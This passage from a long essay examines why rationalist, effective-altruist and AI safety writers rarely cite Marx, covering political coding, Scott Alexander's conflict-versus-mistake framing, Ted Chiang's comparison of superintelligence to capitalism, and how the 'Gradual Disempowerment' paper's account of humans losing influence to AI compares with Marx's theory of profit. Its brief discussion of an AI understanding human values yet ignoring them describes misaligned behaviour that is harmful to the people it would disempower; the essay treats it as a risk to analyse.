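An invented example shows how such a signal can arise and then strengthen itself. Suppose 1,000 people in some community write about the economy, and 50 of them are Marxists. Half of the Marxists cite Marx with approval. So do 2% of the others, who aren't Marxists but find him useful on some point. That makes 25 Marxists and 19 others, so a reader who sees such a citation, and knows nothing else about the writer, should put the chance that she is a Marxist at

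25 / (25 + 19) ≈ 57%,

up from 5% before. Non-Marxists who dislike being mistaken for Marxists now have a reason to look for another source. If nine of the 19 do so, the chance rises to 71%, and the remaining ten have a stronger reason to follow them. In a discipline where 20% of the non-Marxists cite Marx, the same calculation gives only 12%. A sociologist can therefore cite him at little cost, while an equally open-minded writer on a forum where few people do so pays more. Nobody has to forbid the name or even dislike it much.

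People who avoid a name for this reason rarely announce it, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### The norm against political examples

In *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, Yudkowsky (2007) gave the readers who later gathered on LessWrong a general reason to keep political names out of their arguments. He thinks that people evolved in groups where being on the wrong side of a political argument could get them killed, and that they therefore still support every argument for their own side and attack every argument that helps the other.

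Yudkowsky's example comes from AI research on reasoning in which new information can overturn a conclusion. All Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are pacifists, and Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, so is he a pacifist? The puzzle illustrates the logical problem, but Yudkowsky complains that it distracts readers and may make Republican students feel unwelcome. He advises writers to avoid contemporary politics if they can, and to use Louis XVI as the example if their point is political.

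This advice doesn't literally exclude Marx, who died in 1883. The Staffordshire potteries' petition of 1863 is nearly as remote from today's party politics as Louis XVI, and Yudkowsky says he isn't asking anyone to be apolitical. But Marx still has followers and enemies, so a writer who accepts the spirit of the advice would rather use fish farms than *Capital* to explain competition.

The norm has lasted despite some dissent. Posts were still linking to Yudkowsky's essay in May 2026, and some posts that link to it have titles that challenge it, such as "Has 'politics is the mind-killer' been a mind-killer?" (2019) and "Politics is an EA blindspot" (2025).

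The norm is too broad to explain Marx's absence, because it should also have kept out Nick Land and the neoreactionaries, whom Alexander discussed at length in "Meditations on Moloch". If political coding explains the silence about Marx, rationalists must have treated him differently from other political writers.

### Whether Marxists see politics as war

In *Conflict Vs. Mistake*, Alexander (2018) divided people by how they explain political disagreement. Mistake theorists see everyone in politics as a doctor arguing over the diagnosis of a sick state, so they value debate and expertise most. Conflict theorists see politics as a war between groups with opposed interests, usually the elites and the people. They think the powerful already know what they are doing, so the weak need unity and passion more than better arguments.

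Alexander classed Marxists as conflict theorists in a response to an article in the online magazine *Jacobite*, which claimed that socialists never use terms like "aligning incentives". He warned that he was oversimplifying massively and admitted that he had treated conflict theory as an elementary error. He added that his blog attracted people from across the political spectrum except Marxists, and that this might be related to "treating every position except theirs with respect". This is the most direct evidence of political coding from a leading rationalist, although it concerns his blog's readership rather than his citations.

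The label "conflict theorist" fits Marx's claim in *Capital* that force decides the length of the working day. But in the same chapter he describes how competition compels employers too, and how some of them petition for a law against their own practices. He says in the preface that he holds individuals less responsible than other writers do for the social relations that shaped them. A mill-owner who would like shorter hours but can't afford to introduce them alone has an incentive problem, the kind Alexander's mistake theorists specialise in. Marx needs both sides of the distinction, because competition explains why a single employer can't shorten hours but not why many employers fought the law that would have let him, which Marx explains by class interest.

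Readers raised this objection at once. Two days later, in *SSC Survey Data On Models Of Political Conflict* (2018), Alexander listed among the "very appropriate challenges" the point that Marxism began with a "dry incentive-based explanation for why capitalists have to do what they do". He then used an earlier survey of his readers to check whether the distinction captured anything real. One question asked whether intellectual or moral failure does more to explain why some people are wrong about politics. About 80% of his readers chose intellectual failure, compared with 60% of a group from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The figure was 62% among his Marxist readers, the lowest of any political group, and 87% among libertarians.

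Most of the Marxists gave the mistake theorist's answer, at about the same rate as the comparison group. The libertarians differed from that group more than the Marxists did.

Alexander also combined several questions into a score from 0 (mistake theorist) to 1 (conflict theorist). Marxists scored 0.54, the alt-right 0.43 and liberals 0.26. But one question was whether the current economic and political system needs fine-tuning or is "fundamentally bad and needs to be destroyed", and the second answer counted towards conflict theory. A Marxist would probably choose that answer even if he thought all his opponents were honest but confused. The gap between Marxists and liberals is therefore partly a result of including this question in the score.

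Several Marxists who read the blog objected to the classification. In *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), Alexander quotes one who says he mostly uses mistake theory, and another who thinks the distinction lets people dismiss suspected conflict theorists without discussing what they say. A third critic points out that socialists constantly talk about misaligned incentives. Alexander conceded that he had sometimes written "conflict theorist" when he meant "Marxist", and vice versa.

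Richard Ngo, who went on to work in AI safety, rejected Alexander's judgement that conflict theory is less helpful than mistake theory (*In defence of conflict theory*, 2018). In a later post, *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist*, Alexander still thought that simple versions of conflict theory are clearly wrong, but he didn't think this made simple versions of mistake theory right. Still, a reader who learned about Marxists from Alexander's 2018 essay would expect *Capital* to be about villains, and would have little reason to look there for an account of a system that nobody controls.

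### Superintelligence as capitalism in disguise

A month before that essay, the comparison between AI and capital had reached a large audience in a form that AI safety researchers had good reason to reject. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with a scenario from Elon Musk in which an AI told to pick strawberries keeps improving itself until it destroys civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. Ted Chiang, a science fiction writer, observed that technology companies already behave like this, pursuing growth single-mindedly, trying to destroy their competitors and ignoring the damage.

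Chiang found it odd that an AI cleverer than any human would never ask whether its goal was a good one. Then he realised that corporations don't either. The people who run them are capable of such insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it, and it requires them to replace their own idea of what is good with "whatever the market decides". This is close to Marx's idea of the capitalist as "capital personified", though Chiang doesn't mention Marx. He cites the critic Fredric Jameson for the saying that it is easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism, and he asks companies to rethink how they practise capitalism without abandoning it.

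Chiang also considered whether technology companies were spreading fear of superintelligence to distract people from the companies' own conduct, and decided that the fear was probably genuine. But he denied that this made the threat real. In his view, Silicon Valley had unconsciously created "a devil in their own image". The headline of Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang* (2017) called Musk's fear "a projection of his repressed terror of runaway corporations".

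Alexander replied in January 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepted the resemblance as "a good point" and explained it by saying that evolution, markets and electoral politics all optimise for something other than human welfare, and that a superintelligent AI might do the same. People at Facebook know that users enjoy offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

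Alexander, a psychiatrist, argued that superintelligence could resemble capitalism and still be dangerous. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he noted, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible. He added that anyone can produce a plausible story about projection, such as that physicists invented black holes because famous physicists suck up university funding. He also thought Chiang had the history wrong, since the theory came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and technology billionaires took it up later. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, agreed with Alexander in *Two excellent contemporary writers* (2018). He summarised Chiang as arguing that, because capitalism exists and superintelligence doesn't yet, only capitalism is dangerous, and he called the conclusion a non sequitur.

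Alexander and Häggström are right about the logic. If anything, the resemblance supports the worry. A company's members know what people value, yet the company pursues something else, so an AI might also understand human values perfectly well and still ignore them.

Chiang also argued that superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could just as easily imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who only proves theorems. Alexander's post does not address this argument. He told a commenter that he would answer when Chiang made an argument about AI itself, and pointed to an FAQ he had written earlier. Another commenter replied that if superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, it is easy to see that many of them would be dangerous.

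Some of Alexander's readers thought both writers had missed the most useful version of the comparison. One wanted people to worry about AI and capitalism together, because "capitalism running away with AI" was possible even with the weak systems of 2018. Another argued that companies that put profit first were the most likely to build a dangerous AI. A third pointed to the novelist Charles Stross, who had just described corporations as "slow AI" and used their history to predict what computer-based AI would do. A year later, Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call a similar view the structural perspective.

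The most prominent version of the comparison between AI and capital, however, tied it to the claim that nobody needs to worry about superintelligence. Chiang kept making a similar connection. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* reports that he called runaway self-improvement in AI implausible and said that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it. A safety researcher who compared AI to capital could therefore expect some colleagues to take this as the start of an argument against their field. This concern is separate from the political one and might put off even a researcher on the left.

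The exchange may not have put many people off. In 2019 Christiano compared greedy patterns in AI systems with competitive economies, and in 2021 Critch described runaway automated companies. Neither used Marx, but the exchange plainly hadn't made it taboo to compare AI with companies.

### Left-leaning members who don't use Marx

Rationalists and effective altruists both lean left, which makes political coding a less obvious explanation for why they rarely cite Marx. In the 2024 survey of 2,078 effective altruists, 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right, while 7.3% called themselves libertarians. The share who chose "left" had fallen since 2022 and the shares who chose centre-left and centre had grown, partly because some people had changed their position.

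Only 279 people took the unofficial LessWrong survey for 2024, and 258 of them chose a political label:

| Label | Share of the 258 |
|---|---|
| Liberal | 36% |
| Libertarian | 28% |
| Social democrat | 18% |
| Conservative | 5% |
| Green | 5% |
| Socialist | 3% |
| Anarchist | 2% |
| Communist | 1% |
| Others | 2% |

Both samples are self-selected, and nobody knows how well they represent their communities. Liberals and social democrats make up more than half of the LessWrong sample, while socialists and communists together come to ten people, or about 4%. This suggests that "left" on LessWrong usually means liberal or social democratic. The survey of effective altruists doesn't separate socialists from the rest of the left, so it can't show whether socialists are equally rare among them.

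A liberal who wants higher taxes on the rich and more foreign aid can argue for both from an economics textbook. She has no particular need of Marx, who thought such reforms left the basic relation between capital and labour in place. Education probably matters too, since about 58% of the LessWrong respondents worked in or studied computing, and teachers assign Marx mainly in sociology, history and politics. People with these views and this training would seldom cite Marx even if citing him had no political associations.

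Some members worry that the movement looks too left-wing. One commenter on the politics of effective altruism thought that being "coded too far on the left" reduced the movement's impact, partly because it made centrists and conservatives harder to recruit and keep. This worry would be most natural in a movement that already leans left, since outsiders would be likely to believe the accusation. But it concerns the movement's image, and someone who holds it might still read Marx with interest in private.

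A LessWrong commenter went further, writing that the site has "an allergy to basically every category Marx is a member of". The commenter thought the allergy unjustified and listed the categories as armchair philosophers, socialist theorists and pop humanities idols. This is one reader's opinion, but if it is right, LessWrong would be almost as cool towards a conservative philosopher with a devoted following in literature departments, because only one of the three categories is political. Someone else defended the site's attitude by quoting Alexander's 2014 review of Singer's book on Marx, and so was still using as an argument an unfavourable judgement that Alexander had formed largely from a short introduction.

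### Should effective altruists engage with socialism?

A socialist writing on the effective altruists' forum argued that they should engage with socialism because of two beliefs most of them hold. The first is that the world economy allocates resources badly, which is much of why effective altruism is needed. The second is that concern for others can change how people and institutions behave, which effective altruism depends on. Together these beliefs suggest looking for an economy that relies more on altruism and less on self-interest, which is roughly what socialists have always wanted.

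The post gave two reasons why effective altruists rarely engage with socialism. They judge causes partly by how much difference an individual can make, and no individual can replace an economic system. They also think socialist economies have failed. The writer replied that large movements have changed economies, and that socialism's record is mixed, including East Germany but also Cuban health care and the Soviet contribution to eradicating smallpox. The writer thought the main risk of engagement was that it would scare away rich donors.

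Commenters raised practical objections. One noted that the US government spent about $6.1 trillion in 2023, more than 40 times Bill Gates's fortune, and that very little of it went to the causes effective altruists rank highest, so giving voters more money to allocate might not help. Another pointed out that effective altruism works even if only a few people are unselfish, whereas an economy that runs on altruism needs nearly everyone to be, which is a strong objection to socialism as the post defined it. A third complained that the forum examines left-wing views much more strictly than pro-capitalist ones.

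If political coding is at work, we should see people react to the label before they consider the argument, and there is a little of this. The post called for research into alternatives, and much of the discussion turned to big government and command economies. The commenters also gave reasons, many of them good, but these were objections to a socialist programme and hardly addressed Marx's account of how competition drives firms.

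The post came closest to discussing AI risk when it suggested that socialist critiques of capitalism might have alerted effective altruists earlier to the dangers of depending on billionaires and of a competitive race to build AI. This is plausible for billionaires, since socialists routinely distrust rich donors, but less so for the race, because Bostrom was already writing about destructive competition in 2004, before effective altruism had a name.

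### The view that Marx was considered and found weak

Perhaps these communities neglect Marx because his theories deserve it. *Of Marx and Moloch* reaches this conclusion, although its author came to the question as a socialist. When he discovered effective altruism in 2018, he decided that its members overlooked the structural causes of poverty, and he went back to university to study sociology and economics so that he could convince them in their own terms.

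He put his hopes in analytical Marxism. In the late 1970s a group of academics had begun rebuilding Marx's theories with analytic philosophy and rational choice theory, tools that effective altruists would respect. The results disappointed him. G. A. Cohen liked the socialist principles that friends follow when they share everything on a camping trip, but didn't know whether they could work across a whole society. Erik Olin Wright came to favour gradual measures such as a universal basic income. Jon Elster left the group and later joked that its search for a Marxism without nonsense had found an "empty set".

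The author also came to doubt that grand theories help anyone do good. Natural selection is in some sense the root cause of cancer, but a cancer researcher needs to know cell biology. Professional forecasters don't use Marx's theory of history to predict events, and the author assumes they would if it worked. He concluded that perhaps the neglect of sociological theory "just made sense".

This argument is persuasive for choosing between charities, but much less so for structural AI risk, which is itself a grand theory. "Gradual Disempowerment" predicts the fate of whole economies from a few general claims about who needs whom, and Bostrom's 2004 essay relies on natural selection in just the way the cancer example warns against. Researchers who accept such arguments can't reject Marx merely because his theory is equally broad.

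There is also little sign that many rationalists considered Marx closely before setting him aside. One example is Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex review of *Inventing the Future*, a book by the left-wing theorists Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams. Alexander writes that he has never been able to get his head around "the communist paradigm" and that he expects to hate the first fifty books he reads about it. He still gives this one a serious hearing. Srnicek and Williams admit that activist groups run on communist principles tend to fail, and Alexander asks why a whole society run on them would do better.

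Alexander also questions the communists' demand for full automation, because workers probably have more political power in a world that needs them to make things. Kulveit and colleagues later built much of their paper on this idea.

Alexander's essay on Moloch finally changed the mind of the socialist in "Of Marx and Moloch". He had believed that capitalists coordinate to keep the system as it is. Alexander persuaded him that competition and bad incentives operate everywhere, and that no group can change the system alone, "not even the capitalist class". He took this argument as the last blow to his Marxist project, although Marx had said much the same about the mill-owners. Alexander's version is easier to read and doesn't depend on a theory of value, so the socialist may have preferred it on its merits. But he had studied Marxist sociology for years and still came away thinking that the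 idea came from Marxism's opponents.

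## Audience management in papers and policy work

If audience management explains why AI safety research rarely cites Marx, authors who know the parallel with his work should mention him in conversation but leave him out when they write for reviewers, donors or politicians. The paper by Kulveit and colleagues is a good test case because some of its six authors have since discussed it in interviews and on forums.

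### What the authors say in conversation

No mention of Marx by any of the six has turned up, in the paper or elsewhere. The fullest informal record is computer scientist David Duvenaud's interview with 80,000 Hours, which runs more than two and a half hours. It was recorded in August 2025, seven months after the paper came out, according to Wiblin's summary. Duvenaud, one of the six, mentions capitalism once, saying that the choice between it and socialism matters for people's quality of life but that they will probably survive either. He uses "class" in a social sense only for the Saudi princes' cousins, who live on make-work jobs.

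Some of Duvenaud's language resembles Marx's. He fears that civilisation is heading for "growth for growth's sake", and he describes a start-up, Workshop Labs, that plans to give people AI assistants trained on their own data, so that each person would control "their own means of production". But that phrase has long been in common use, and Duvenaud's term for destructive competition, "Molochian dynamics", comes from Scott Alexander.

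He also says that many people who hear the worry about AI domination conclude that "these are like just socialists" who don't understand how much wealth free trade creates, a reaction that an author might want to avoid. He sympathises with that reaction, and calls himself "a huge liberalism enjoyer". His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds that a pro-capitalist outlook is so dominant among AI developers, and even among their critics, that they can hardly imagine another system.

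Duvenaud expects some listeners to take him for a socialist. Nothing he says suggests that he thought of Marx and chose not to mention him. He asks why nobody has studied the problem in depth before and answers that "certainly people have", but he names none of them. Elsewhere he credits Robin Hanson on how cultures drift and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on competition in space. He also cites Allan Dafoe for the claim that Prussia began educating its people because armies with muskets needed better-educated soldiers. The paper cites much the same kind of sources.

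Duvenaud's comments on free markets in the interview are warmer than the paper's, which is the opposite of what audience management predicts. He says it would be "a huge tragedy" if the podcast led people to think they were in a zero-sum game and needed to fight more. He is managing an audience here too, but he worries about what listeners might do rather than what they might think of him. Someone with that worry would have reason to avoid Marx, a theorist of class struggle, even among friends.

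On LessWrong, a critic of the paper couldn't see how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and wondered whether it would take "a very aggressive anti-capitalist state". A co-author could easily have brought up Marx in reply, but instead said he expected AI systems to gain legal rights, and that this would weaken people's position first. Kulveit's reply to someone else, about how an AI should treat a person whose values conflict, didn't mention Marx either. The parallel may appear in other replies, in Forethought's interview with co-author Raymond Douglas, or in Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*, which has a segment on property and power.

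How much should one silent interview count? Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an author who is hiding the parallel would let it slip in half of all long interviews, while one who has never thought of it would stumble on it in 5%. Silence then multiplies the odds of audience management by

0.50 / 0.95 ≈ 0.53.

A reader who began at 25% should drop to about 15%. But a podcast with a large audience is hardly private, so a careful author might mention the parallel in only 10% of such interviews. The factor is then 0.90 / 0.95, and the reader drops only to 24%. Early drafts or letters to reviewers would be a much better test.

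### "Fairly aligned"

The wording of Kulveit and colleagues' paper gives readers more reason to suspect audience management. They call present social systems "fairly aligned", meaning that the systems broadly produce what people want, and in a footnote they decline to judge whether the systems are "ethical or just". They use the word "capitalism" only when quoting a 2021 article by Leggett, who criticises corporate capitalism directly.

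AI safety papers criticise markets and lobbying in their own words, for example when discussing the tobacco industry or AI companies' reasons to oppose regulation, but they mostly do not name the economic system. An author who wanted to make a left-wing criticism without sounding left-wing might write this way.

The reason may also be innocent, since a narrow claim is easier to defend. The paper concludes that people will lose influence, so it has to assume they have some now. Someone who thinks workers are already powerless would ask what difference AI makes. The argument doesn't depend on whether present systems are just, because an unjust government still needs soldiers and taxpayers. Trying first to prove that capitalism is unjust would have lost many readers before the paper got to AI, without strengthening the argument.

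Duvenaud's examples support the innocent reading. He told 80,000 Hours that even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers, and he counts the Soviet Union among the worst governments in history. If people are protected because their rulers need them, that protection exists under any economic system, and blaming its loss on capitalism would be misleading. The innocent reading therefore seems to explain "fairly aligned" and the footnote better. It explains less well why a paper with so much on the economy hardly uses the word "capitalism", although economists often prefer to write about markets.

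At least one of the six probably knew how people react to that word. The paper lists Deger Turan at the AI Objectives Institute, a group that compares markets to AI systems with badly chosen goals. When a critic on an online forum accused the institute of having a political agenda, its co-founder Peter Eckersley answered that the group was "trying quite hard" to avoid one and wanted input from people with other political views. The institute also said it did not want to dismantle capitalism, only to find out which incentives markets lack and whether to add them. One commenter observed that if you say capitalism could be improved, people suspect a Trojan horse, or think you have toned down your real opinion to win mainstream support. It is unknown whether this experience affected the wording of "Gradual Disempowerment".

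### Reviewers

Little evidence suggests that machine-learning reviewers would penalize a paper for citing Marx. They seem more likely to object to its assumptions about AI. Duvenaud says that most of his colleagues who expect human-level AI fairly soon have left for AI companies, and that those who remain are often dismissive of the idea. He hears the same doubts from philosophers, statisticians and economists.

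An author who wanted to please such reviewers would have played down the danger of AI before leaving out Marx. Kulveit and his co-authors put "existential risks" in their subtitle. One of them, David Krueger, goes to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in a T-shirt that reads "Just don't build AGI", meaning AI that can match people at nearly any task. Duvenaud also has tenure, which he says lets him work on something that most people disagree with. Researchers who still need a permanent job may be more careful, but citing Marx would add little controversy to a paper that already predicts the end of human influence.

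### Funders

The incentive from funders is easier to document. Much of the money for AI safety comes from people who got rich in technology, and researchers know this. In the same interview, Duvenaud describes a project to train language models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1930, and test how well they predict later headlines. He asks for somebody who has "sold their company" to take it on as a public good.

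He isn't especially deferential to the rich, though. He later calls the heads of the AI companies "oligarchs" and says they have already failed to coordinate on the problem they were supposed to solve. Fear of donors is a weak explanation for why an author willing to say this in public would not cite Marx. It could plausibly affect more cautious authors, but the effect would be hard to detect because applicants can guess what might put a donor off without the donor ever complaining.

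Matthew Butterick makes a similar argument in *Extinction-level capitalism*. He expects that AI working as intended will gradually erode liberal democracy by strengthening existing trends, above all the concentration of capital. Butterick is a self-employed writer, designer, programmer and lawyer, so he needs neither grants nor the approval of reviewers, and he put capitalism in the title. His case fits the theory that incentives shape vocabulary. But he had a separate reason to blame AI companies, because in 2022 he found his own works in their training data.

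### Legislators of both parties

The pressure to avoid citing Marx is probably strongest in policy work, where a researcher needs votes from people who disagree about nearly everything else. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, who calls himself a democratic socialist, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. The bill has not become law.

Many voters in both parties worry about the pace of AI, so supporters of regulation can hope for Republican as well as Democratic votes. A researcher who advises them has good reason to avoid anything that would help opponents call a bill socialist, which is already easy because Sanders is leading the campaign for a ban. For example, quoting Marx in a briefing for a Republican senator would be unwise, even if the passage were relevant.

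But this can't explain the wording of "Gradual Disempowerment", which appeared in January 2025, about twenty months before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. The explanation also fits briefings and testimony much better than academic papers, which few legislators read. If audience management matters, policy documents from 2026 should mention Marx less often than technical papers from the same groups. But the papers mention him so rarely that this difference would be hard to measure.

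### Advice on messaging

Effective altruists have discussed what to hide from newcomers. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, collects a decade of their advice to one another. In 2011 an influential member told a high-school student that a careers group should talk about "lives saved" in public and tell its "hardcore members" about existential risk. Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that existential risk couldn't be the movement's public face, because only "sending money to Africa" was immediately recognisable as good. Alexander agreed that year that supporters of AI risk charities should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

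The advice shows that prominent people in these communities were willing to manage an audience, but they wanted to play down AI risk itself and lead with global poverty. None of the advice that Weiss-Blatt quotes concerns Marx or capitalism. In 2014 a communications specialist listed fifteen topics that might put newcomers off, including cryonics, insect suffering, eugenics and polyamory, but not socialism. People write such lists about things their own members talk about, so the omission suggests that there was little interest in Marx to hide. Rob Bensinger, who handled communications at Yudkowsky's institute, even suggested "macroeconomic policy reform" in 2016 as a possible public face, so he evidently considered economics a safe subject.

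Weiss-Blatt concludes that the founders planned from the start to mislead donors and recruits. Her quotations support a weaker claim. Most come from public forums, where a secret plan would have been easy to find, and a 2019 guide told members to mention a wide range of causes so that nobody would feel tricked. Techdirt reports that AI safety organisations now test their messages on people of different parties, ages and levels of education. This is political audience management, but the messages are about human extinction and a moratorium on AI.

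Weiss-Blatt quotes Jan Kulveit from 2018, seven years before he co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment". Kulveit wrote that he had joined the movement two years earlier and found that its core members cared most about the far future, while much of its public material was about poverty. He was happy with their priorities but uneasy about the gap. He said that, with some exaggeration, it resembled "a conspiracy or a church", where outsiders get the easily digestible ideas and discover very different ones as they go deeper.

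## Where Marx and structural AI risk disagree

If Marx's theory differs too much from theirs to be useful, that alone could explain why researchers leave him out, without any political motive. The two accounts disagree about what drives competition, whether an economy can grow without workers, whether being needed was ever good for workers, how widely the theory applies, and who loses. Some of these disagreements would matter to a government deciding what to do about AI, while others mostly concern how to describe the same events.

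### Competition as cause or as enforcement

Alexander attributes the pressure on firms entirely to competition. Firms sacrifice things they value because rivals would otherwise replace them, so the pressure would end if the rivals disappeared. Marx instead explained competition by the nature of capital. In the *Grundrisse* he describes competition as the way "the many capitals force the inherent determinants of capital upon one another". In the twelfth chapter of *Capital*, he says that competition makes sense only to someone who already knows what capital is, just as the planets' apparent paths across the sky make sense only to someone who knows how they really move.

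The same chapter gives an example in shillings, each worth twelve pence. A workshop makes 12 articles in a day. Each article uses up sixpence of materials and equipment, and the day's labour adds six shillings to the value of the whole batch, so each article sells for a shilling. The workers get five of those six shillings and the capitalist keeps one.

One capitalist then finds a way to make 24 articles with the same labour. He undercuts his rivals by charging tenpence and takes in 20 shillings. After paying 12 for materials and equipment and five for wages, he keeps three shillings instead of one. His rivals have to copy the method or lose their customers. The price falls to ninepence, so he takes in 18 shillings and again keeps one.

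Up to this point the example works like one of Alexander's traps, since everyone has made an effort and nobody has gained on anyone else. Marx then adds that if workers buy these articles, it now costs less to keep a worker alive. If wages fall from five shillings to three as a result, every capitalist's gain rises from one shilling to three. The competitors in Alexander's traps get nothing in return for what they gave up, whereas Marx's capitalists, each seeking a temporary advantage over his rivals, together gain a lasting advantage over their workers, even if none of them intended it.

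The two theories make different predictions about a monopoly. Alexander's account implies that a company that bought up all its rivals would be free to be kind, while Marx's implies that it would keep trying to expand. Nintil lists several cases in which firms stopped competing with each other. Makers of cathode ray tubes, whose market was dying, formed a cartel to reduce production in an orderly way. PayPal's staff were working 100-hour weeks to beat Elon Musk's company X.com until early March 2000, when the two companies negotiated an equal merger. The merged company went on pursuing growth, as Marx would expect, but this is weak evidence for his theory because the company still had other competitors, and investors who could have put their money elsewhere.

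Marx's position has a gap too. It doesn't explain why a mill-owner without rivals would keep expanding instead of spending his profits on racehorses. Marx can say that an owner who stopped expanding would no longer be a capitalist, but that only follows from how Marx defines the word. Elsewhere in the same notebooks he writes that capital can exist only as many capitals, so he hardly had a theory of what a single one would do. The best explanation of why real owners keep reinvesting is still that they would otherwise fall behind their rivals, and Alexander's simpler theory covers that.

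In the competitive markets that Kulveit and colleagues describe, both theories predict that firms will replace people with AI. They disagree about what would happen if the leading AI companies merged into a single project. If rivalry causes the danger, a merger would remove much of it. If Marx is right, a merged project that still had to earn a return would have reason to cut wages and expand. A government considering such a merger would need to know which theory is correct, but a researcher describing today's race among AI companies would not.

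### Whether an economy can grow without workers

Marx held that only living labour creates new value. Machines and materials pass on the value they already have, and no more. He therefore divided a capitalist's spending into constant capital (*c*), which goes on machines and materials, and variable capital (*v*), which goes on wages. With *s* for surplus-value, the rate of profit is

*s* / (*c* + *v*).

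Suppose that capitalists spend 80 on machines and materials and 20 on wages, and that workers produce 20 of surplus-value. The rate of profit is 20 / (80 + 20), or 20%. The capitalists then automate, and spend 95 on machines and materials and 5 on wages. If workers still produce as much surplus-value as they receive in wages, surplus-value falls to 5 and the rate of profit to 5 / (95 + 5), or 5%. Without any workers, wages and surplus-value are both zero, and so is the rate of profit.

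Harder work or lower pay can't make up for this. In the second case, workers create 10 of new value, 5 for themselves and 5 for their employers. Even if they worked for nothing, the rate of profit could not exceed 10 / 95, or about 10.5%, and this ceiling falls as living labour shrinks.

Larry Liu, in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, infers from Marx that high technological unemployment is unlikely under capitalism, because capital as a whole depends on wage labour for its profits, and workers who lose their jobs to machines become cheap enough to make expensive robots less attractive. This conclusion seems to contradict "Gradual Disempowerment", which describes an economy that keeps growing while labour's share of it tends to zero. On Liu's reading, Ricardo took the threat of lasting unemployment more seriously than Marx did.

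Liu adds, correctly, that Marx's prediction has held so far. But no earlier machine could do nearly everything a person does, so the record is weak evidence about AI that could. The argument from cheap labour also has a limit, because wages have to cover food and rent, and running an AI system can cost less than that.

For Marx, full automation eliminates profit only when it covers the whole economy. In *Equalisation of the General Rate of Profit Through Competition*, a chapter in the third volume of *Capital*, he argues that competition pushes every capital towards the average rate of profit, whatever surplus-value its own workers produce. Take two firms with a capital of 100 each. One employs people and produces 20 of surplus-value, while the other is fully automated and produces none. The average is 20 / 200, or 10%, so each firm earns 10. The automated firm's owners could not tell from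 their accounts that automation was destroying the source of profit.

Marx had used similar reasoning against the economist George Ramsay, who pointed out that wine sells for more after some years in a cellar, although nobody has worked on it in the meantime. Marx answers in the *Grundrisse* that Ramsay assumes that capital brings profit, "like a healthy tree brings fruit". He argues that time in the cellar creates no value, and that capitalists merely take such delays into account when they divide the surplus-value among themselves. The wine merchant's profit would then come from workers employed by other capitalists, and an economy made up only of wine cellars would make no profit.

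Most economists think the argument about automation fails, and a hypothetical economy that produces only grain shows why. Its farms use some grain as seed, trade some for equipment made from grain, and pay their workers in grain.

| Method | Seed and equipment | Wages | Harvest | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 20 | 120 | 20% |
| Mostly automated | 95 | 3 | 120 | 22.4% |
| Fully automated | 97 | 0 | 120 | 23.7% |

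The first row has the same proportions as Marx's example. Each new method uses less grain in total for the same harvest, so farmers adopt it and their rate of profit rises. The economist Nobuo Okishio proved a general version of this in 1961. If firms adopt only methods that lower their costs at current prices, and real wages stay the same, the general rate of profit cannot fall.

Marx's arithmetic goes wrong because it holds the value of machinery fixed. By his own account in the *Grundrisse*, a thing's value under competition depends on the labour needed to reproduce it, not the labour that originally went into it. As farms use less labour, each measure of grain is worth less, including the grain that serves as equipment, so *c* shrinks along with *v*. On the fully automated farm, reproducing things takes no labour, so every value is zero and Marx's formula gives 0 / 0, which is undefined.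 The harvest is still 23 more than what the farm used up.

Marx knew that machinery becomes cheaper, and he counted this among the influences that slow the fall in profits. Some Marxists, including Andrew Kliman, object that Okishio prices machines at their cost after an improvement, although their owners paid the earlier price. That is a fair point about losses on old equipment, which can be heavy when technology changes fast, but it doesn't show that the fully automated farm would earn nothing year after year.

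The table contains no labour values, so it also illustrates Ian Steedman's objection in *Marx after Sraffa* (1977). Steedman showed that prices and the rate of profit can both be calculated from the physical quantities of inputs and outputs and the real wage, which makes labour values unnecessary for this purpose. Around 1900, the Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev had already argued that an economy in which machines make machines without human labour could still yield a profit.

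Some of Marx's followers have asked whether a machine could create value in his sense. George Caffentzis argued in 1997 that it couldn't, because labour creates value only insofar as workers can refuse to work. But Nick Dyer-Witheford and two co-authors suggested in 2019 that an AI with general intelligence might count as an "artificial proletarian". Marx's wage labourer owns his capacity to work and sells it, and Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. If such a system sold its services and spent the proceeds on computing power, *v* would be its running costs and *s* the value it produced beyond them. Capital could then keep expanding without people, even on Marx's theory of value.

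A defender of Marx can also give up the prediction about profit and treat "value" as a description of how capitalist societies organise work. An economy without workers would then no longer be capitalist. But its machines would keep running, and calling it something else wouldn't restore the influence people had lost over it.

This is the deepest disagreement, because Marx's theory of profit rules out what "Gradual Disempowerment" predicts, unless he would have counted AI systems as workers. The objections to his theory are strong, and a researcher who accepts them has good reason not to use it. That researcher could still use what Marx says about competition, reinvestment and political influence, which doesn't depend on his theory of profit.

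### Whether being needed protects people

Kulveit and colleagues regard an economy's need for workers as a kind of protection. Marx saw that need as the way exploitation happens, and he thought workers depended on employers far more than employers depended on any one worker. In the *Grundrisse*, he calls the free labourer a "virtual pauper" because he can earn his food only if some capitalist has a use for the work he does beyond what is needed to pay for it. If none does, he can't do the work that would pay for his food either, and he has to live on alms.

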